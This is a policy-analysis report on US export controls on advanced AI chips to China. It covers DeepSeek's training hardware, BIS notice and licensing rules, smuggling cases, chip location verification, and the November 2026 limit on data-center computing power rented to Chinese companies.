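The hardware used to train DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026 with up to 1.6 trillion weights, is in dispute. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained it in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. In December 2025, The Information had reported, also from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop an upcoming model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). If these reports are right, V4's performance is little evidence of what weaker chips can do. In *DeepSeek-V4*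 (2026), the company reports that the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 350 of 527 report-writing tasks in Chinese, but that test favors a Chinese company's model and covers only one kind of work.

Huawei's chips have since handled part of the training of V4. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had carried out post-training on the 1.6-trillion-weight version (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adapts a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and usually takes far less arithmetic than that initial training. In *SLAI T-Rex*, a Shenzhen institute describes similar work to make V4 better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. Its supervised stage used about 10,000 high-quality examples, and the large model's average score on these problems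 rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. This improvement in one specialty gives little idea of whether the same chips could have trained V4 from the beginning. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chips had succeeded at inference but that their makers still struggled with training.

By September 2026, developers had trained models with around a trillion weights on Chinese chips, but nobody had confirmed training one with two trillion, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026). China had several larger models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of their developers had advertised using Chinese chips to train them, even though it would have been good publicity. The article estimates that training a two-trillion-weight model would take about 60,000 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 30,000 H100s or H200s. Based on peak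 speed alone, 38,000 910Cs would be enough, so the estimate assumes that they achieve a much smaller share of their peak than the Nvidia chips do.

DeepSeek plans to try again in 2027, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its V5 model, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources. DeepSeek is further along with inference. It already serves V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on Ascend chips and has published the code it uses, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported on December 2.

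### The argument that software makes limits futile

Gupta and colleagues concluded from Hunyuan-Large that export rules generally cap how much arithmetic a chip can do, while programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same arithmetic. A chip that was harmless when officials set the limit can therefore become useful a few years later without any hardware changes. Lowering the limit reduces American companies' sales and only gives manufacturers a new target. Meanwhile, Chinese buyers stockpile, smuggle and rent chips, and Chinese factories improve.

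They recommended relying less on hardware. The US government could identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety, set up regularly updated tests for them, and compare the world's best models with what Chinese developers can build.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes the case more cautiously. It separates improvements that depend on large amounts of computing power from those that also work at a small scale, and argues that the second kind would continue even if the supply of better chips stopped. On this view, export controls can slow Chinese developers but cannot completely keep them from building models near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence that the limits make hardly any difference to what Chinese developers achieve.

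### Replies to the argument

The techniques are available to everyone. Google researchers introduced bfloat16, and Microsoft developed DeepSpeed, the software that Tencent used to split its model across chips. An American company with H100s can use the same tools and copy DeepSeek's published methods. *Part III* of a series on security mechanisms built into AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that efficiency gains usually improve larger models as well, so developers with more computing power should stay ahead.

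Suppose software triples what every chip can do each year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power learns of each improvement immediately. It reaches the leader's present level in about two years. If its computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs about 14 months. The leader advances in the meantime, so the developer stays about 14 months behind as long as both grow at the same rate. DeepSeek was closer than that in early 2025. One likely reason is that American companies divide their chips among many projects, so a rival can come closer to matching the computing power used for a single training run than a company's whole fleet. Chinese developers can also learn from models that others have already released.

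How useful the delay is depends on what a government is trying to prevent. If it wants its own companies to have the best models, efficiency gains that everyone shares pose little threat. If it wants to keep a rival from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, the limit only delays the rival. Aarne and Petrie accept this. They expect the countries with the most computing power to use the delay to prepare defenses, and conclude that it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves. That conclusion is reasonable only if those countries do prepare.

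Chinese developers also name computing power as their main constraint. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). Liang had an interest in getting the bans lifted, but his engineers had less to gain when they reported in a technical paper that they had designed V3's network for up to 16,384 chips and installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". In October 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still described DeepSeek as unable to buy the computing power it needed. By then, Beijing was also restricting imports of chips that Washington had approved, so US rules were only part of the reason.

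The reports about Blackwell chips at DeepSeek also fit Aarne and Petrie's view that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the 2023 revision, because they suggest that one of the world's most efficient developers still wanted the restricted chips. Hunyuan-Large is evidence against that view if Tencent's README is accurate, because the H20 was a legal workaround that came after the revision. The two cases are compatible, since a large company can train a good model on legal chips at several times the hardware cost and still be willing to take risks for better ones.

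### What would have happened without controls

None of these cases shows what models Chinese companies would have trained if they could have bought any chip. V3's strong results might therefore mean that the controls failed, or that they worked and DeepSeek would have been ahead of OpenAI without them.

As a rough guess, if DeepSeek had filled its network's capacity of 16,384 chips and they had run at the same efficiency, it could have trained V3 in about a week. Over the original 57 days, it could have done about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3's design needs far fewer operations per token. But DeepSeek might not have bought the other 14,000 chips, which would have cost about $400 million at H100 prices.

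Easier access to chips might also have changed how DeepSeek worked. With more H100s, its engineers would have had less reason to spend months reducing network traffic, and might never have found some of the methods that other developers now use. They would also have had less reason to help Huawei. Shan and Patel say DeepSeek provides software and demanding models in exchange for Huawei's chips, and they expect it to be using mainly Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. A full assessment of the controls would have to weigh these effects against the computing power they withheld.

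The public record also overrepresents successes. Companies announce models that work, while the R2 failure became known only because people talked to a newspaper. Developers say even less about projects they never started for lack of chips.

Gupta and colleagues suggested that the US government train models on deliberately limited hardware to find out what Chinese developers could achieve. This could replace a disputed figure like "three-quarters" with a measured one. The experiment would work best for a single training run on a known chip. Officials would still have to guess how many runs a company could afford and how many ideas it dropped because its chips were in use.

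## Monitoring sales of chips below the limit

Only sales records show how many chips a buyer has, which a data sheet on a chip's speed cannot show. BIS can consult export filings for shipments from the United States, which name the recipient and the quantity. But an exporter does not have to notify BIS or ask its permission before selling a chip below every limit in 3A090, so the agency can examine the buyer in advance only when it requires a notice or a license. Since 2023, BIS has reviewed sales of some weaker chips through a notice procedure, letters about individual products and, in 2026, a licensing policy with its own performance limits.

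### The notice for gray-zone chips

BIS wanted the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception because prior notice would let it and other agencies evaluate the national security risk of chips in this range before they reached China, according to *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088* (Albanese, 2023). The memo, from a BIS office director to White House budget officials, called the exception a "prior notification and approval process", which is a more accurate description because BIS can refuse.

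The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure:

1. The exporter checks the chip. NAC covers chips listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them, except data-center products that meet paragraph a. The L40 and the RTX 4090 qualify, but the H100 does not.
2. The exporter checks the buyer. NAC applies to Macau, the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them, wherever they operate. An exporter can't use it where the embargoes or the rules on military users and blacklisted companies require a license, so it mainly concerns China.
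3. The exporter obtains a written purchase order, unless it is sending a commercial sample.
4. At least 25 calendar days before shipping, the exporter files a notification online. It gives the chip's TPP and performance density and attaches a data sheet or other evidence of how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip.
5. By the 25th day, BIS either confirms that the exporter can use the exception and issues a number, or tells it to apply for a license.
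6. The exporter enters the number in its export filing. The code C67 identifies these shipments, according to the Cargo Systems Messaging Service's *New BIS License Types C67 (NAC) (Notification required) and C68 (NAC)*.

The 25-day clock stops if the government runs out of funding, so a notification filed just before the 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025 could have taken 68 days.

An exporter can file one notification for repeat sales of the same chip to the same user, up to the quantity and value stated in it. Those figures can be estimates of future sales, so BIS learns the most a buyer might receive and has to check export filings to find out how much the exporter actually shipped.

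The notice also covers only the sale into the country. In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) moved transactions that need no notice, including transfers within China, into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized. If a Chinese company buys 500 chips under NAC and resells them to another Chinese company, BIS gets no second notice unless other rules require a license for the new user.

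### Why exporters may avoid the notice

*License exceptions*, the filing guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows only one recipient and one end user per notification and bars distributors from taking part. BIS returns notifications that name more. These conditions suit a manufacturer selling servers to a company it knows, but they make notification nearly useless for gaming cards, which reach thousands of customers through importers and shops. This may be why Nvidia introduced the slower RTX 4090 D for China even though the RTX 4090 was eligible for License Exception NAC.

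Nvidia avoided the notice for data-center chips too, by selling the L20 in China instead of notifying BIS about the L40.

BIS does not appear to have published figures on how often exporters use NAC, although the C67 code should make the shipments easy to count. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that Chinese buyers had few chips of this kind or that they had bought slightly weaker ones that needed no notice.

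A gaming card's data sheet does not show how the buyer will use it. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that the April 2024 rule did not clarify what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" means. The rule also gave exporters no guidance on how to determine where a company is headquartered, which decides whether they need to file.

The NAC exception appears to have survived the November 2026 rule. That rule removes several license exceptions, but Morrison Foerster traces them to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. NAC is more than a year older than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also still recognized exceptions for advanced chips in May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)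 told exporters to seek licenses for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries unless an exception applied.

### Letters about individual products

BIS can require a license for a product without changing the control list. It sends a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement on a particular chip, or any chip above a stated level, because it might end up in a prohibited use, such as a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia received one about the H20 in April 2025, and the requirement applied immediately.

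Unlike a published threshold, which applies to every exporter, a letter applies only to the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets its own letter. Outsiders also have to rely on what the recipients disclose. Nvidia had to tell investors about the H20 letter because of the $4.5 billion charge, but a smaller company with less at stake might say nothing.

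In a letter, BIS can use criteria that are missing from 3A090. The H20 letter covered memory bandwidth and link speed, which the published limits for processors did not include. BIS could have added both to the list almost as quickly, because the main export-control statute exempts BIS's rules from the usual requirement to propose a change and wait for comments. But a new limit would have applied to every manufacturer's chips, including products that BIS had not yet examined.

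A letter helps with monitoring because future sales then require license applications, which name the buyer and the quantity. The letter gives BIS no information about chips already delivered, and Nvidia had been selling the H20 for more than a year.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened China to the H200 with a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule uses a chip's performance to determine how officials review a license application, while 3A090 uses it to determine whether the chip needs a license. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second can receive case-by-case review for China and Macau. The table compares four chips with these limits, using published speeds for dense arithmetic.

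| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is more than four times the main threshold in 3A090 and 0.4% above the TPP of the MI325X, a chip the rule lists as an example of one that qualifies. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

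Performance is only the first condition. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant must certify or document that:

- US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the exports will not take factory capacity away from chips for US users;
- total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States since it went on sale there;
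- no military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or have remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips;
- an independent US laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the country.

The applicant must also list intended remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. If the buyer rents out computing power, it needs BIS's approval to share model weights trained on the chips with users not named in the license. This is unusual for a hardware rule because it restricts the trained model as well as the chips.

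An application without these certifications still faces a presumption of denial, as does one for a chip above either limit. The presumption also covers chips shipped to China from a third country and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Shanghai company might therefore get a license for H200s in China but would probably be refused one for its data center in Malaysia.

The cap makes it harder to design chips for China alone. Exports are limited to 50% of a product's US sales, so a manufacturer can't export a product under this policy if it has no US sales of it. The manufacturer must also explain any change to the specifications since the chip's launch, so it can't easily sell a special version under an established name. These rules block much of the approach that produced the A800 and H800, at least for chips that need a license under this policy. They don't affect chips below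 the limits in 3A090, so Nvidia can still design new graphics cards to stay under those limits.

### What the conditions can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | A chip that is faster than the license allows | How many chips a buyer later connects |
| 50% cap | Excessive licensed sales of one product | A single buyer's total across all products |
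| Customer screening and security plan | A buyer with no credible procedures | Whether its staff follow them |
| List of remote users | A banned customer that uses its own name | Front companies and customers who join later |

The laboratory measures TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time. The laboratory need only test a representative sample of the chips, which it chooses. If 5% of a large shipment were the wrong chips, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be only 39%.

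A test is useful when a manufacturer has slowed a chip down and BIS wants to confirm it. It adds less for the H200, an ordinary commercial product whose speed is well known. The testing has to take place on US customs territory, so Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, must first enter the United States. This also lets the government collect the 25% tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026 on certain advanced chips, including the H200, that enter the country and then go abroad.

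The 50% cap is the only condition that limits quantity. If US customers had received a million H200s since launch, Nvidia could export 500,000 to China, which is a great deal of computing power. The cap is based on cumulative US sales, so it rises as US customers buy more. AMD would have a separate allowance for the MI325X, and the same Chinese customer could buy chips under both.

The list of remote users works best for a data center with a few large customers. A Chinese cloud company may have thousands of customers, most of them in China, and the list includes only those the company expects when the exporter applies. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate. It expected about 100 additional applications a year. Reading that many is manageable, but investigating them would be a large task if each included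 a long list of customers.

Even with these gaps, licensing gives BIS much better information than a threshold does. BIS knows the buyer, product and quantity for each licensed sale, and can add up one company's purchases. It had no license applications for the H20 before April 2025.

### What Nvidia shipped

In February 2026, Nvidia said the government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers but it had not yet earned any revenue from them. Its licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October 25 were less than $3.3 billion. At $27,500 a chip, the price assumed earlier for the H100, that would be at most about 120,000 H200s.

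That is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. At the same price, those chips would have cost $16.5 billion. Under the 50% cap, US customers would have needed to receive at least 1.2 million. Nvidia may not have recorded all the shipments as revenue, some chips may have belonged to customers from other countries, or the reported number may be too high. BIS should be able to tell which explanation is right from its license files and the laboratories' certificates, but outsiders have only revenue figures and press reports.

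Chinese import restrictions kept Nvidia from using all its licenses, so there was little chance to see whether the US policy's checks would work at a large scale.

### Smuggling estimates and the Megaspeed case

Licenses and notices cover only buyers who use legal channels. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts cannot count these chips directly and have to work from court cases, resale advertisements and interviews with traders.

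If all 140,000 chips in the median estimate were as fast as an H100, they could do about two-thirds as much arithmetic as the 1.46 million H20s that the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated would be installed by the end of 2025. Those chips would have been smuggled in a single year, while the H20 total covers nearly two years of sales. At the low end of the range, smuggling would provide little computing power compared with the H20s.

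Criminal cases show that single operations can be large. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators cited charges that people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, conspired to export about $510 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. At about $275,000 for a server with eight H100s, that would be nearly 15,000 chips, or a tenth of the median estimate for 2024. The senators also cited reports that Nvidia chips had reached the Chinese technology company Alibaba through the Thai company OBON. These are allegations, and the letter describes the diversion involving Nvidia's cloud partners as possible.

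Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, is harder to classify. It bought roughly $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, according to a New York Times investigation in October 2025. US officials were looking into whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules, and Singapore's police said they were investigating it under local law. Nvidia said at the time that it had visited the company's sites and found no sign of chips being diverted.

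Investigators would have to establish where the chips are and who uses them. Moving restricted chips from Malaysia to China without a license is smuggling, but keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to a Chinese company over the internet was a legal gray area until the November 2026 rule. Either could explain large orders from a young company with Chinese connections, and investigators cannot tell which from sales records alone.

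The controversy over Nvidia's customers grew in November 2026. The Information, which published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, also reported that Jensen Huang's personal ties had enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the new BIS rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen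 Huang hearing* (2026).

### Enforcement in Washington and Southeast Asia

BIS is a small agency. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $191 million, which had to cover every controlled product from machine tools to aircraft parts. Nvidia's data-center business had that much revenue about every four hours in the fall of 2026. In 2025, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the suspected shipments passed. Inspectors can visit a data center, but they can count only the servers there that day. In China, they also need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce.

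BIS therefore depends on exporters and other governments. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved servers worth about $390 million, some of which went on to Malaysia. Fraud charges let Singapore punish a false statement made there without enforcing another country's export rules. They are of little use if the buyer tells the truth and the supplier doesn't ask many questions.

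In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance US AI chips. Companies must notify the government at least 30 days in advance, which gives officials a chance to stop a declared shipment before it leaves port. Smugglers can avoid this check by labeling servers as ordinary computer parts and not applying for a permit.

The US government considered these measures insufficient. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so BIS will also learn about some of the exempt shipments. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip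 controls.

The change is difficult for governments that have courted both American and Chinese investors. Okun and Viterale argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (2026) that businesses in Singapore and Malaysia will find it harder to belong to both technology ecosystems. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies applying for licenses. Washington needs customs officers and police in these countries to find diverted chips, and it may get less help if their governments see the rules as directed at them.

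### Chips that report their location

Location verification could replace some inspections. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, and would require exporters to report chips found in the wrong place. The main changes in BIS's November 2026 rule do not include such a requirement. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that could help customers locate their chips, but installing it would be optional.

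The usual proposal is to estimate a chip's location from how long a message takes. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. That range includes the data centers across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip to a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

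The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from a different machine. If a chip stops responding, its owner may have smuggled it, switched it off or disconnected it from the internet for security. An inspector would still have to investigate to find out which, but could start with the chips that had stopped responding instead of choosing sites at random.

Location checks could also reduce legal sales. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 soon after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips, and a chip that regularly contacts a foreign server would give the regulators more reason for concern. The proposals apply to products already on the control list, so they would leave out chips below the limits. A chip in Johor could pass every location check while a customer in Shanghai used it over the internet.

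## Counting computing power by data center

The computing power a developer in Shanghai can use limits what it can train, regardless of who owns the chips or which country they are in. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the assumption behind the October 2022 controls as "performance = quality × quantity". The thresholds in 3A090 restrict the quality of each chip. To restrict quantity as well, BIS has controlled supercomputers, drawn up quotas for whole countries and, since November 19, 2026, limited how much computing power a data center can provide to Chinese customers without a license.

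### The supercomputer rule of 2022

Under the 2022 control, an exporter needs a license to send a chip or computer knowing it will help build, run or repair a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 large server racks. In 2023, BIS extended the rule to Macau and the other countries in Group D:5.

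This control covers many chips that 3A090 leaves out, including the H20, because it applies to items in the lightly controlled entry 3A991. Even when the H20 did not otherwise need a license, exporters needed one if they knew the chip was going into a Chinese supercomputer. At published speeds, it takes 4,546 H20s to reach the 32-bit limit. H100s are much faster at 64-bit arithmetic, so 1,493 of them are enough to reach the 64-bit limit.

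The measure suits weather forecasting and weapons simulation better than AI, which mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia cut the H20's 32-bit speed by only about a third, much less than it cut the chip's speed at AI arithmetic. A cluster of 4,546 H20s therefore counts as a supercomputer, although it is only as fast at AI arithmetic as about 680 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 total about 137 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, which is under the limit.

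The volume limit is also a weak point. It keeps the definition from covering unrelated computers across a city, but an operator could avoid the definition by spreading a cluster over several halls so that no space of 41,600 cubic feet contains enough chips to qualify.

The rule then depends on what the exporter knows. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company ignores warning signs or avoids finding out. But a distributor that sells 50 servers to a reseller may genuinely not know where they will end up. In April 2025, officials avoided this problem for Nvidia's H20 by requiring a license for the chip itself, so nobody had to show what Nvidia knew about a particular data center.

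### Quotas for countries and orders

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have counted chips by country. It required a license for the most powerful chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies could keep buying them with few restrictions, while China and the other D:5 countries remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Poland and India, would have had the same basic quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s.

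The quota had large exceptions. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without counting against its country's quota. Thirty such buyers could have received 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year quota. American and allied cloud companies with special approval could also place up to 7% of their computing power in any one of these countries, which would be 70,000 H100s for a company with a million. The quotas applied only to chips above the main limits in 3A090, so a country could have bought any number of H20s.

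Even so, the rule came close to a real cap for an ordinary large buyer, which made it unpopular. Harithas (2025) warned that a bloc of countries in the middle group might chart a "Third Way". In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and US partners, according to Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. A copy from August 2026 on CustomsMobile still includes the instruction for license applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in an order and to file separately for each country with an allocation.

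The Trump administration considered its own quantity rule in a March 2026 plan, which might have required countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. The main changes in the November rule include no similar requirement.

### Owning chips abroad and renting them

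A Chinese company that can't import chips can try to use them in another country. BIS first addressed this with a rule based on ownership. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere.

The Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same section as its new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new requirement. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), this announcement left some exporters unsure whether the old requirement had lapsed too. Not until May 31, 2026, did BIS publish guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement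 still applied. It also told legitimate data-center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Shanghai company's German subsidiary could therefore buy 5,000 H100s only under a license, but could rent the same number from an unrelated German cloud company without one. In January 2026, the month BIS reopened H200 sales to China, the Institute for Security and Technology noted growing interest in Congress in restricting such rentals and said the two developments sent "mixed signals".

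### The limit of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule restricts rentals of computing power by controlling the chips supplied to data centers. A supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will serve a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Wiley reads the rule as keeping BIS's old position on cloud services but reducing how much that position exempts. News coverage has gone further, describing the rule as treating remote access as an export.

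The table shows how many chips fit within the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 333 |
| Any chip at the January 2026 licensing limit | 21,000 | 571 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | About 5,285 | 2,270 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |

At $27,500 each, 758 H100s cost about $21 million. This would be a small cluster for a commercial data center, but it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about 153 days if the chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take more than four and a half years. The limit applies to TPP, which measures speed, and does not restrict how long a customer can use the chips. A patient developer could therefore train a good model without a license, though probably not a leading one, since leading developers now use far larger clusters.

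Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Linked data centers count together. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".
- A change of use can require a license. If an operator buys 4,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the new use even though no chip has moved.
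- Assembling the chips into a foreign product makes no difference. US rules normally disregard small amounts of American content in foreign goods, but a server built in Taiwan around Nvidia chips is covered.

Data centers that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days to get a license or, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "face future export restrictions". That period ends on February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's analysis. The threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but much less so for one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals "contestable". Operators can reasonably answer that they relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

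BIS will review applications case by case. That makes it easier for a Chinese company to rent chips abroad than to own them, because the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The difference makes some sense because an operator can cut off a customer more easily than it can recover chips it has sold.

The limit matters less in Malaysia and four other countries, where most buyers now need a license for advanced chips regardless of how they plan to use them. American cloud companies do not need that license if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), but the limit still applies to what they rent to Chinese customers.

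### Recommendation systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says they don't pose the same national security threat as other advanced AI. Chinese retailers and social media companies with customers abroad need a lot of computing power to run these systems, and without an exemption many would have needed licenses to run an ordinary shopping app.

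The same chips can run recommendation systems and train language models. ByteDance and Alibaba run enormous recommendation systems and also develop language models. Recommendation traffic falls at night, when a company could use the idle chips to train other models. An operator could look for signs of this, such as chips that run at full power for weeks or exchange unusually large amounts of data with each other. But recommendation models also need training, and many now resemble language models, so the signs would be ambiguous. The clearest check is probably a contract that limits the customer to particular software, if the operator controls what runs on its machines.

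### Whether chips outside 3A090 count

The new license requirement covers chips listed under 3A090 (except separate high-bandwidth memory), computers that contain them, and related items. A supplier that ships only unlisted chips needs no license under this provision, however many it ships.

Suppose a Malaysian company fills a data center with 20,000 H20s and rents all of them to a Chinese developer. Their combined TPP is 47.4 million, nearly four times the limit. They match about 3,000 H100s in arithmetic and nearly 24,000 in memory bandwidth. The November rule does not apply because the H20 is not listed. The supercomputer rule covers the H20 but not data centers in Malaysia. The letters that restricted the chip in April 2025 concerned China and Chinese companies, and the owner here is Malaysian. The site could therefore operate without a license, unless BIS sent the supplier another letter.

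A site with both listed and unlisted chips is harder to judge. If an operator rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers, those chips total 11.1 million TPP. Adding 5,000 H20s raises the total to 22.9 million if unlisted chips count. In that case, a supplier who knew the operator's plans would need a license to deliver one more H100. If only listed chips count, the operator has room for another 58 H100s.

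The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule offers some support for both readings. One passage describes the concern as access to "a significant volume of computing power", which would include any chip. Another describes it as access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors" (SI is the administration's term for AI), which points to listed chips only. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

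BIS could count every accelerator toward a data center's total without requiring a license for each one. That would cover sites that mix listed and unlisted chips, but shipments to a site filled only with H20s would still need no license, because none would include a listed chip. To cover those shipments, BIS would have to extend the license requirement to unlisted chips bound for large data centers, as the supercomputer rule already does for China.

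### Splitting the work

BIS also leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer from a D:5 country or to all of them together. It refers in one sentence to a data center serving "an entity" from such a country and in the next to one serving "companies". Under the first reading, a data center could rent 758 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, while under the second the ten would have to share 758. The second is simpler to enforce, because under the first a developer could have friendly companies sign contracts on its behalf.

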